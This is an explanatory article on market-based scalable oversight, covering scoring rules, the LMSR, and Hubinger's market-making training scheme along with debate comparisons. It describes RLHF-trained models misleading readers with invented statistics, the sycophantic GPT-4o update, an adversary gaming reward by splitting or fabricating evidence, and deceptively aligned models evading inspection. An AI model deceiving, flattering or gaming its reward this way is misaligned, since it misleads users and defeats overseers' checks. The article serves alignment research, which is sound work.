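# Market-based incentives for supervising AI answers that humans cannot check

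## The supervision problem and how a market pays for better forecasts

Market-based oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Each adapts the prediction market, an exchange where people bet on whether an event will happen and the price estimates its probability. Here the participants, who may be people or AI models, bet on whether an AI system's answer is right or on what a well-informed person would conclude about it. They earn a reward for improving the forecast. Developers then use the price, or the arguments that moved it, to train or grade the system.

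Such schemes are needed because the usual method of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on raters who can recognise a good answer. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the human supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided. In those tasks the supervisor has no access to ground truth, meaning a correct answer that can be observed independently of what the participants say.

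### When a rater cannot tell right from convincing

RLHF raises human approval of a model's answers, but it makes them more correct only to the extent that approval correlates with correctness. If raters give a correct answer and a convincing but wrong one the same rating, training does not favour the correct one, and it will favour the wrong one if that is easier to produce.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on human readers. They hired 35 people and showed each one a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its supporting argument. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained by RLHF, using a reward model built from public chatbot ratings, readers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, while its accuracy barely changed. On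 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In one argument about the finances of open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the reader gave them as the reason for agreeing. In a parallel test, student programmers judged computer programs and could write and run their own checks. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

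How far these numbers describe ordinary training is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the study's code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88% of the training examples. The reward model was not given the passage. They reran one of the three settings with the full text and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human readers.

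The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but the mechanism is less so. The bug illustrates it, because a grader that has not seen the passage can reward only how an argument sounds. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial products. One case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified the problem. Some expert testers had found the new version slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

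Debate is a well-known attempt to help the rater judge answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements while a human judge picks the winner. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) points out that the judge only has to choose between competing solutions, not find one. In Irving and colleagues' analogy with complexity theory, a judge working alone can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Results in practice have been less consistent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger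 models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairings. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

### Scoring one forecaster

Debate ends in a verdict. A market ends in a probability, and its payments build on an older device for paying a single forecaster.

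Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening. A simple scheme would pay the forecaster the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If they report a probability of *r* for the event, they expect to earn 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*), which increases with *r*. They therefore earn the most on average by reporting 1, which exaggerates their belief.

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports their true belief. The logarithmic rule is a standard example, and Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, write it as

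$$s_i(r) = a_i + b \log r_i$$

where *r*ᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome *i*, the outcome that occurred, *a*ᵢ is a constant, *b* is a positive number that sets the size of the stakes, and the logarithm is the natural one. To see why it rewards honesty, take a yes-or-no event that the forecaster believes has probability *p*. Leaving out the constants, a report of *r* has the expected score

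$$p \log r + (1-p)\log(1-r)$$

The slope of this expression is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*). It is positive when *r* is below *p*, negative when *r* is above *p*, and zero only at *r* = *p*. For the forecaster who believes 0.60, an honest report has an expected score of −0.673. Hedging at 0.50 lowers that to −0.693, and boasting at 0.90 lowers it to −0.984. (The scores are negative because the logarithm of a probability is. Adding the same constant to every payment makes them positive and changes no incentive.)

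Many sensible-looking bonus schemes give people a reason to misstate their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their student programmers $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. A student who was only 60% sure could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

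Even a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from a forecaster who cares about expected money and has no other stake in the event. A risk-averse forecaster will report a less extreme probability than they believe, and one who profits elsewhere from a high forecast may be willing to lose money on the score to report one.

### Paying for improvement

Paying every member of a crowd by a scoring rule is expensive, since ten people with the same knowledge collect ten payments, and it leaves the sponsor with ten forecasts to reconcile. The economist Robin Hanson found a way round both problems. In the market scoring rule that Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes, there is one public forecast at any time. Anyone may replace it, provided they pay what the old forecast earns under the scoring rule and collect what the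 new one earns. If outcome *i* occurs, the person who made report number *t* receives

$$x_i = s_i(r_t) - s_i(r_{t-1})$$

This pays traders for improving the forecast. A trader cannot change the previous report, so subtracting its score does not change the trader's best choice, which is still to report their true belief. A trader with nothing to add can leave the forecast alone and receive zero, while one who makes it worse has to pay.

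The subtraction also controls the sponsor's cost. Each intermediate report's score is added in one payment and subtracted in the next, so the payments sum to the last report's score minus the opening report's score. A hundred traders who together move the forecast from 0.30 to 0.80 cost the sponsor exactly as much as one trader who makes the whole move.

The sponsor's money also gives traders a reason to trade. In an ordinary exchange one trader's gain is another's loss, so a rational trader should wonder what the person on the other side of the deal knows. If all traders reason this way, none of them will trade, a result economists call the no-trade theorem. Chen and Pennock explain that a subsidy solves this problem because the traders as a group can then make a profit.

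However, the honesty guarantee covers only a trader who acts once. Someone who expects to trade again may first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then collect a larger payment for correcting the error. Chen and Pennock therefore describe market scoring rules as only "myopically" incentive compatible. The same problem arises whenever a training scheme gives a model several moves.

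### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Built on the logarithmic score, Hanson's device becomes the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, the standard formula for running a prediction market automatically. In practice traders buy and sell shares instead of announcing probabilities. A share in outcome *i* pays 1 if *i* happens and nothing otherwise. Write *q*ᵢ for the number of shares in outcome *i* that traders hold, and *q* for the whole list of these numbers. The cost function is

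$$C(q) = b \log \sum_i e^{q_i/b}$$

A purchase that changes the holdings from *q* to *q*′ costs *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The price of a very small amount of outcome *i* is the slope of the cost function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

The prices lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. Buying shares in an outcome raises its price and lowers the others. The formula gives a price for any purchase at any time, so a trader doesn't need someone else to take the other side.

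Take a yes-or-no question with *b* = 100 and a "yes" price of 0.30. A trader believes that the true probability is 0.60 and buys "yes" shares until the price gets there. That takes 125.3 shares and costs 56.0, an average of about 0.45 a share, because the price climbs during the purchase. If the event happens, the shares pay 125.3 and the trader has gained 69.3. If it does not, the trader has lost the 56.0. The logarithmic score gives the same figures directly:

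$$100\log\frac{0.60}{0.30} = 69.3 \qquad\qquad 100\log\frac{0.40}{0.70} = -56.0$$

A trader who believes the event has a 60% chance expects a profit of 0.6 × 69.3 − 0.4 × 56.0, or 19.2, from moving the price from 0.30 to 0.60. Stopping at 0.50 would reduce the expected profit to 17.2, and continuing to 0.80 would reduce it to 8.7. If the old price was right and the event has a 30% chance, the move from 0.30 to 0.60 loses 18.4 on average.

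Losses on bad trades help pay for gains on good ones. Suppose this market opened at 0.50, an earlier trader pushed the price down to 0.30, and a later trader moves it from 0.60 to 0.80 before the event happens. The earlier trader loses 51.1, the trader in the example gains 69.3, and the later trader gains 28.8. The sponsor pays the difference, 47.0, which is what a single move from 0.50 to 0.80 would have cost the sponsor.

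The liquidity parameter *b* sets how many shares it takes to move the price. With *b* = 1,000, those 125.3 shares would raise the price only from 0.30 to about 0.33, while with *b* = 10 they would raise it almost to 1. Gains and losses for a given price move are proportional to *b*, and so is the sponsor's risk. For a market with *n* outcomes that opens at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, which happens when traders drive the price of the true outcome to 1. At *b* = 100, this limit is 69.3 for two outcomes and 230.3 for ten.

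Unequal opening prices change the bound. A yes-or-no market that opens at 0.30 can cost its sponsor up to 120.4 if the event happens. But a sponsor who believes the 0.30 is right should expect to pay at most 61.1. Hanson showed that the maximum expected cost is *b* times the entropy of the opening prices, a measure of how uncertain they are.

Chen and Pennock call choosing *b* "more art than science". If *b* is too small, one careless trade can swing the forecast, and if it is too large, the price responds slowly and the sponsor risks a large loss. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used *b* = 100 in two-outcome markets among language models and gave each model 100 dollars to start with. The trade worked out above would cost more than half of that.

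### When no outcome arrives

In these examples, nobody is paid until someone observes whether the event happened. Settlement, the step that determines what each trade pays, is easy for an election or a football match, and commercial markets mostly stick to such questions. Sports make up roughly 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi, one of the two large public exchanges, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026). Questions that call for scalable oversight tend to lack a clear outcome that someone can observe. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the examples of whether a policy caused the effect that people credit it with and whether a post counts as misinformation.

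An observed outcome settles the market, and it also discourages informants from leaving out relevant context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong without one. An evaluator thinks that an event has a 10% chance. An informant knows a fact that would raise the estimate to 40% on its own, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. If the evaluator pays according to how useful the information seems when it is revealed, the informant earns more by leaving out the context. Payment based on the observed outcome would reverse that. Under an LMSR with *b* = 100, an informant who knows that the real chance is 20% loses 4.7 on average by moving the price from 0.10 to 0.40, and gains 4.4 by moving it to 0.20.

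Several proposals use a substitute for the outcome. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses a human's judgement after hearing the arguments. One model predicts what the human will think at the end, and another writes text meant to shift that opinion as far as possible from the prediction. The proposal depends on people getting closer to the truth when they have heard the strongest available arguments, at least on the questions that matter.

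Another stand-in for the truth is a later trader's forecast. This idea comes from peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to others' reports. In the self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues, trading stops at random, and the last forecast settles the bets of everyone except the final few traders, who receive a flat fee. The last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts, so should know the most. The design assumes that traders share the same prior probabilities, reason perfectly, and hold pieces of information that are independent of one another given the truth.

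A market can also use evidence to settle bets. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) let traders submit evidence alongside their forecasts, and the market closes once it has received a preset number of pieces. It then draws the winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. Their main example is predicting which language model is better at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. They assume that somebody can verify each piece, and that traders may withhold evidence but do not fabricate it.

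The last substitute is a game for claims that no single observation could prove or refute, such as "Some dose of this drug is safe for every future patient." No number of healthy patients proves this claim, and harm to one patient rules out only one dose. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) have traders bet on the result of the game. A verifier names a finite set of doses and a falsifier answers with a finite set of patients, which leaves a claim about only those doses and patients. The method assumes that somebody can eventually check this remaining claim.

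## The proposal to train a model to predict a human's final judgement

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* replaces the observed outcome with the opinion a person reaches after hearing the arguments. RLHF's reward model also predicts opinions, but they come from raters who usually see only the answers, with nobody pointing out the flaws. Once Hubinger's model can predict a person's considered opinion, a developer can ask it a question and get that opinion without taking the person through the arguments.

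### The training loop

The proposal involves two models and a human, H, who can weigh arguments but may be unable to answer the question unaided. The market maker M predicts H's eventual opinion, and the trader Adv writes arguments. In the simplest version the question is a claim that is either true or false, and M's prediction is a probability. Training on one claim works like this:

1. M reads the claim, along with any arguments made so far, and gives a prediction *p*ₜ.
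2. Adv reads the same text and writes an argument intended to shift M's prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The developer adds the argument to the text and returns to step 1.
4. The loop ends when M's prediction stops moving or after a set number of rounds.
5. H reads the claim with all the arguments and gives a final estimate, *p*\*.

Hubinger later corrected the post to also let Adv ask M any question while writing an argument. Adv can then quote M's answers to other questions as evidence.

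H's one estimate grades every prediction that M made along the way. M's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is at each step

$$L_{M,t} = -p^{*}\log p_t - (1-p^{*})\log(1-p_t)$$

This is the expected logarithmic score with its sign reversed and with H's final estimate in place of the true probability. It is lowest when *p*ₜ equals *p*\*. Adv's loss depends only on how far the prediction moved:

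$$L_{\text{Adv},t} = -\,|p_{t+1} - p_t|$$

Adv's reward is therefore the size of the shift in M's prediction. M makes no prediction after the last argument, so the developer either uses H's estimate instead or runs M once more.

Suppose the claim is that a drug trial's analysis is sound, and M's prediction starts at 0.30. Adv points out that the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data, and the prediction rises to 0.70. Adv then points out that a third of the patients dropped out, and it falls to 0.45. Nothing else Adv writes changes the prediction. H reads the arguments and also settles on 0.45.

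| M has read | M's prediction | M's loss | Adv's reward for the next argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.30 | 0.738 | 0.40 |
| The point about the analysis plan | 0.70 | 0.823 | 0.25 |
| Both points | 0.45 | 0.688 | 0 |

M's loss cannot reach zero here because H remains unsure. When H ends at 0.45, the lowest loss any prediction can achieve is 0.688. Training raises M's opening prediction from 0.30 and lowers the 0.70 it predicted after reading about the analysis plan. On similar claims, M should then start closer to H's final view and react less to the same argument, so Adv can earn less. At the intended end point, M opens at 0.45 and no argument changes its prediction. Critics doubt that training would settle there, and they doubt that an opinion must be correct because it has stopped changing.

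Adv's reward differs from a trader's payment under a market scoring rule. If H's estimate settled such a market, with *b* = 1, a trader who moved the price from 0.30 to 0.70 would lose 0.085 on average, because the move took the price further from 0.45. A trader who then moved it back to 0.45 would gain 0.135. Adv gets 0.40 for the misleading move and 0.25 for the correction. Only M is rewarded for accuracy, and Adv's role is to find whatever M has failed to take into account.

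After training, the developer keeps M and discards Adv. Hubinger expects Adv to be of little use by then, because M keeps absorbing Adv's arguments, which keeps changing Adv's task. M can answer a new question immediately, without any arguments or a human present.

### Why a stable price reflects arguments nobody has made

Hubinger arrived at the scheme by imagining a prediction market with a trader who can influence the event. A "yes" share costs *p* and a "no" share costs 1 − *p*. The trader has a budget *B*, too small to move the price by trading, and can take an action that changes the event's probability from *p* to *q*. The trader buys "yes" before raising the probability, or "no" before lowering it. The expected profit is

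$$B\,\frac{q-p}{p}\ \text{ if } q>p, \qquad\qquad B\,\frac{p-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if } q<p$$

Suppose the price is 0.30 and each trader has $10. A trader who can raise the probability to 0.70 buys 33.3 "yes" shares, which are then worth $23.33 on average, for a profit of $13.33. A trader who can lower it to 0.10 buys 14.3 "no" shares and makes $2.86 on average. In both directions, the profit grows with the distance between the old price and the new probability.

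Suppose the price is stable even though such traders are free to act. If the price were 0.30 and someone could still raise the event's probability to 0.70, people who knew this would buy until there was no profit left. A stable price therefore approximates the probability the event would have after traders had done everything they could to influence it, even if they have not yet started.

In the training scheme, H's final opinion takes the place of the event, arguments take the place of actions, and M's prediction is the price. If M predicts 0.45 and some unused argument would move H to 0.60, Adv can earn 0.15 by making it. Training on H's estimate then moves M's initial prediction closer to 0.60. When no such argument remains, M's prediction should match the view H would hold after considering every argument for and against, which Hubinger calls a reflective equilibrium.

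The analogy is inexact in two ways. Adv gets the same reward for raising M's prediction as for lowering it by the same amount, whereas the trader's profit per unit of movement depends on the direction. Training also stops after a limited number of rounds, while a market can stay open to new information. Hubinger's answer is to continue until M's prediction settles. At that point no single further argument should move it much, because Adv would already have used any that could. This reasoning covers arguments that work alone, but it gives less assurance about a chain of arguments in which only the last one has any effect.

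### Answers in free text

A model that gives only probabilities for yes-or-no questions is of limited use, especially since it will sometimes be wrong and offers no explanation. Hubinger's extension has M predict the text of H's final answer. Language models suit this task because they already assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

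The loop stays the same, except that H finishes by writing an answer. M's loss measures how poorly its distribution predicted that answer, and a natural choice is the negative logarithm of the probability M gave it. If M gave H's eventual answer a probability of 0.02 at the start and 0.20 after two arguments, its loss would fall from 3.91 to 1.61. Adv's reward rises with the difference between M's distributions before and after an argument. After training, the developer draws an answer from M's distribution, and that answer can include the reasons H would have given.

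Hubinger sees the clearest gain over debate on open questions. Suppose engineers want to know why a power grid failed, and there are five plausible causes. Two debaters would each defend one cause, so the judge would hear the case for only the two most convincing. In market making, Adv can raise a third cause in a later round, then a fourth, as long as each one changes the prediction. Hubinger concludes that market making should come at least as close as debate to the judge's considered view.

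Free text also makes Adv's reward harder to define. People can word the same opinion in many ways, and a measure that compares strings of words treats each wording as a different answer. An argument that persuaded H to answer in French would shift M's distribution almost completely without changing H's mind about the power grid. A developer would need a measure that compares the meanings of answers.

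### Paying a liar to change your mind

After working out the scheme, Hubinger noticed that it resembled an older idea of Katja Grace's. In *how to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace considers a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an informant with plenty of evidence. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but cannot tell what the informant has left out. The informant could therefore make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. The buyer also can't offer a bonus for the truth without already knowing it.

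Grace's solution is to pay the informant every time the buyer changes their mind within a fixed period. If the evidence as a whole supports "yes" but the buyer still believes "no" near the end of the period, the informant can collect one more payment by handing over the rest of the evidence. An informant who wants as much money as possible will therefore never leave the buyer with the wrong conclusion, although some evidence may stay hidden if it would not change that conclusion.

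The buyer can cheat by learning the truth and refusing to admit a change of mind. Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to acting on their stated belief, or betting on it, if the period ends without further evidence, so that refusing to update would hurt the buyer. The scheme can handle questions about what somebody ought to do, and the informant need not share the buyer's values or even understand them. It requires only some chance that the full evidence would change the buyer's mind. A buyer who draws the wrong conclusion from the full evidence will still get the wrong answer.

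Paul Christiano, a researcher who also worked on debate, considered the idea and rejected it. According to *AI safety via market making*, he objected that a liar who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more payments.

The same problem affects Adv's reward. Adv earns 0.4 for moving M's prediction from 0.3 to 0.7 in one step, but 1.2 for moving it to 0.7, back to 0.3 and then to 0.7 again, although the final prediction is the same. Splitting the evidence increases the reward only if the pieces move the prediction in different directions, so four arguments that each raise the prediction by 0.1 still earn Adv 0.4 in total.

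To see where the extra reward comes from, suppose Adv knows two facts that support the claim and one that counts against it, each just strong enough to move M between 0.3 and 0.7. M updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and takes each fact at face value. If Adv reveals all three facts together, M moves to 0.7 and Adv earns 0.4. If Adv reveals a supporting fact, then the contrary one, then the other supporting fact, it earns 1.2. With more facts on both sides, it could keep alternating for longer.

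The extra payments would ruin Grace's buyer, but a developer loses nothing by giving out extra reward. In training, the harm comes from the delay. If the rounds run out before Adv runs out of facts, H judges the claim on only part of the evidence, and M learns to predict that judgement. M is partly protected because it predicts H's final judgement rather than H's current one. Once M has learned that Adv usually follows a supporting fact with a contrary one, it should react less to the supporting fact.

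### The case for per-step myopia

Hubinger replies that Adv should maximize only the reward from its current argument. This per-step myopia removes the reason to hold evidence back. In the example with three facts, a myopic Adv would reveal both supporting facts at once, because that produces the largest immediate shift in M's prediction, from 0.30 to 0.93, and earns Adv 0.63. Only the contrary fact could then move the prediction, so Adv would reveal it next, lowering the prediction to 0.70 and earning another 0.23. After two rounds, H would have all the evidence and could judge it as a whole.

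A developer can encourage Adv to be myopic by giving each argument credit only for the shift it caused. But Adv may learn to plan ahead anyway, or the training procedure may reward planning in a way the developer has overlooked. The scheme therefore needs a way to check whether Adv is myopic.

Hubinger calls the need for a myopic trader a feature of the proposal because, he argues, nearly every training method needs some kind of myopia. Debate needs per-episode myopia, where an episode is one complete debate. A debater may plan several moves ahead within a debate, but it must not care about later debates. A debater that did care could become deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well throughout training so that developers will deploy it, and then pursues some other goal.

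Hubinger thinks per-step myopia should be easier to verify than myopia over a whole debate. A debater has to plan over several moves, so an inspector who finds planning inside the model must work out whether it stops at the end of the debate. An inspector of Adv would only have to check whether it plans across steps at all. Hubinger considers this the most important safety advantage of market making over debate.

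The difference may be smaller than it sounds. One step in the loop is an entire argument, which a language model writes a word or word fragment at a time, and a good argument takes planning from start to finish. An inspector who found planning inside Adv would still have to check whether it stopped at a boundary, though that boundary would be the end of the current argument, which is much nearer than the end of a debate.

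Myopia also discourages Adv from making arguments that need more than one round. Suppose a proof is too long for a single argument and its first half is unconvincing on its own. A myopic Adv gets no reward for writing the first half, so it will choose any argument that shifts M now, even slightly. An Adv that planned ahead might write the first half and get the reward in the next round. Making the arguments longer reduces the problem but gives H more to check at once.

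### Cross-examination

Adv writes whatever moves the prediction, which may be false, and H may have no way to find out, whereas Grace assumed that the buyer could verify every piece of evidence. To address this, Hubinger adapts a technique proposed for debate. The developer attaches to each argument a saved copy of the version of Adv that wrote it. In later rounds, Adv can question the copy to look for contradictions and examine it with transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a model.

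Suppose M's prediction is 0.45 and Adv raises it to 0.80 by inventing a laboratory result, which earns Adv 0.35. In the next round Adv can question the saved copy, show that the result is invented and bring the prediction back to 0.45, which also earns Adv 0.35.

M's training is what deters a myopic Adv from lying, since exposure happens in a later round. H ignores the invented result and ends at 0.45, so M's prediction of 0.80 has a loss of 0.986, whereas staying at 0.45 would have given a loss of 0.688. M should gradually learn to disregard claims that will not survive questioning. Adv then gains nothing by lying, because its lies no longer move the prediction.

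This depends on M recognising such claims before anyone has exposed them, and on Adv being able to catch them. Hubinger acknowledges that the technique discourages only lies that Adv can detect, but hopes that Adv will be able to detect all of them.

### Using M to oversee both models

Cross-examination does nothing to keep M, the model that people will use, honest. As a safeguard, Hubinger proposes having M check both models during training. M gets access to the model under inspection and answers a question about whether it is behaving myopically, as intended. The developer uses the answer to add a term to the inspected model's loss that penalizes signs of planning ahead.

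Training should make M a more useful overseer. As M gets better at predicting what H would conclude on reflection, its verdict on a model should come closer to the one H would reach after a thorough investigation. This works only if many of the training questions are about overseeing models.

Asking M about itself is circular, because a deceptive M could give a reassuring answer. The plan therefore depends on timing, and Hubinger hopes that M will detect planning in itself when it first appears and that the penalty will remove it before M becomes capable of deception. Hubinger notes that an independent overseer could also watch over a debate, so this part of the design is not unique to market making. Market making requires developers to keep two different models safe, whereas debate has one model arguing both sides.

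Although M only makes predictions, it may still need supervision, because its predictions can affect H's final judgement. Adv chooses its arguments in response to M's current prediction, and those arguments shape H's opinion. The lowest loss M can achieve also depends on how certain H ends up: it is 0.688 if H finishes at 0.45, but only 0.056 if H finishes at 0.99. If M took this into account, it could reduce its loss by giving early predictions that provoked Adv into one-sided arguments and left H sure of the answer, whether or not the answer was right. Hubinger therefore wants M to act as a counterfactual oracle, a predictor that ignores the effects of its own predictions.

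Hubinger gave theoretical arguments for these safeguards and asked for experiments on how well the training would work. Early implementations did not test the safeguards. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version of the loop without the training steps, and Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the loop by prompting one model to play both M and Adv.

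## Informal arguments about when that training finds the truth

Hubinger's proposal included no proof that M would end up predicting correct answers. In the comments under *AI safety via market making*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah liked the idea of looking for the point where a person's mind stops changing. But he doubted that market making could handle questions as hard as debate can, or that the training would settle on true answers. Hubinger's replies made the scheme far more powerful in theory, but they required H to trust answers from M that H cannot check.

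### Questions too long for the human to check

Shah compared the two methods using NP and PSPACE, the complexity classes in Irving and colleagues' analogy. NP covers problems with proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Large sudoku puzzles are an example, since a completed grid is easy to check even though it may be hard to find. PSPACE allows unlimited time but only a polynomial amount of memory. A typical problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Nobody knows how to write short proofs for such problems in general, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every possible reply, and the replies multiply with each turn.

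Debate is a game of this kind. One debater makes a claim, the other attacks its weakest part, and the judge sees only one of the possible lines of play. A debate judge only compares arguments, but H in market making has to reach the right conclusion from them, with no reason to trust whoever wrote them. Adv must supply something close to a complete proof, so Shah concluded that market making can only solve problems in NP.

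In Shah's example, H must add up a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. If the list is 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6 and 9, the total is 37. In a debate, a dishonest debater who claims 38 has to give a sum for each half of the list, and says 17 and 21. The opponent challenges the 21. The dishonest debater splits it into 5 for 1 and 4, and 16 for 6 and 9. The opponent challenges the 16, and H adds 6 and 9 and gets 15. Each challenge halves the list, so 1,024 numbers take ten levels. In market making as Shah understood it, H would have to do all 1,023 additions. With market making, a developer would therefore have to accept either easier questions or much longer transcripts for H to read during training.

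Hubinger answered that Adv could shorten the proof by quoting M. Suppose H ignores every argument except those of these two forms:

- The sum of a list containing only *a* is *a*.
- The sum of this longer list is *z*, because M's most likely answer for the first half is *x*, its most likely answer for the second half is *y*, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

M is unexploitable if Adv has no argument that H would accept and that would change M's answer. Hubinger proved by induction that an unexploitable M gives the correct sum for every list. For a list of one number, H accepts only the number itself, so Adv could exploit any other answer. If M is right about every list shorter than *n*, then *x* and *y* are correct for a list of *n* numbers, because both halves are shorter than *n*. H can check that *x* and *y* add up to *z*, so the only argument H will accept gives the correct total. Adv could use that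 argument to change any other answer M gave.

H needs to read only one argument, however long the list is. If M at first gives 16 as the sum of 6 and 9, Adv can correct it using the two numbers themselves. The corrected sum, 15, then supports a correct sum for the last four numbers, which supports a correct sum for all eight. Because of this exchange, Hubinger amended the proposal to let Adv ask M any question.

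### From sums to every computable problem

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extended the induction to Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Suppose the question is whether a machine, starting in a given state with a given tape, will finish by answering "yes". H can check a single step, and accepts either an argument that the next step ends the computation with "yes" or "no", or an argument that it leads to a new state and tape from which M predicts "yes" or "no". The induction runs over the number of steps left, so an unexploitable M is right about every computation that eventually stops.

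The tape may grow too long for H to read. Hubinger therefore let the text contain pointers, which are references to other text that H can open a little at a time. With pointers, market making reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. Hubinger also described a version without pointers, in which Adv and M answer questions about details of the computation, such as which symbol is at a certain position after a certain step. H can read these questions even for a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps, which would never finish in practice, because the number of any step has at most 91 digits. This version reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

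| Method | Class reached | Problems in that class |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to imitate H | P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time |
| H judging answers directly | NP | A computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory |
| Market making that quotes M | EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
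| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A computer can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time |
| Market making that quotes M and uses pointers | R | Some program always solves them eventually |

Irving and colleagues supplied the entries for direct judging and plain debate. The entries are lower bounds, so better proofs could move a method further down the table. Within a week, Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) moved several alternatives to market making down by showing that they reach EXP too. One was imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model.

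Saying that a method "reaches" a class is a weaker claim than it sounds. Hubinger's definition requires that H could follow some polynomial-time strategy under which any M with the lowest possible loss would answer every problem in the class correctly. H need not be able to verify the answers. The definition assumes that M can be as powerful as necessary, that training finds the optimum, and that H knows which arguments to accept for each kind of problem. Debate also loses most of its advantage without such assumptions, dropping back to NP if the players are not optimal and the judge relies only on what the judge can verify.

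One commenter on the complexity post argued that such results cannot show that a real system is safe, because the proofs assume perfect players and nobody can build a machine that solves large problems outside P in a reasonable time. Shah agreed that real models will not be optimal but still found the proofs useful, just as a learning algorithm deserves more trust if it provably works under ideal conditions. Shah also objected to reading the classes literally, since a person can solve a small enough puzzle from one of the hardest families in NP but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Hubinger accepted that the results are best taken as analogies for how powerful the methods are in theory.

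Debate has also relied on unrealistic players. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the original debate result needs an honest debater who can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they try to remove that requirement. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer market making to debate for systems that people could actually train. It does refute the claim that market making is limited to NP in principle, if H is allowed to rely on M.

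### When justifications run in circles

Shah next objected to that reliance. M is often wrong during training, and Adv can quote one of its wrong answers. If H believes the quoted answer, M learns to match H's mistaken judgement.

The induction avoids this because every claim about a list rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers that H can check. Shah gave an example in which the claims do not get simpler. Adv answers that 8 − 5 = 2 and cites M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8. When the question is 2 + 5, Adv answers 8 and cites M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Both answers are wrong and each supports the other. (H could catch errors in sums this short, but they stand in for equations so long that H can check each rearrangement but not the result.) The same would work with any other wrong number. If M's outputs were 8 − 5 = 40 and 40 + 5 = 8, H would find no inconsistency.

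Hubinger replied that, for any problem a computer can solve, H could in theory insist on arguments that always lead to simpler claims. Shah thought this was no more realistic than expecting H to write down a perfect description of everything H wants. Half a list is clearly simpler than the whole list, but for a question such as whether a government should adopt a policy, nobody can say in general which related questions are simpler.

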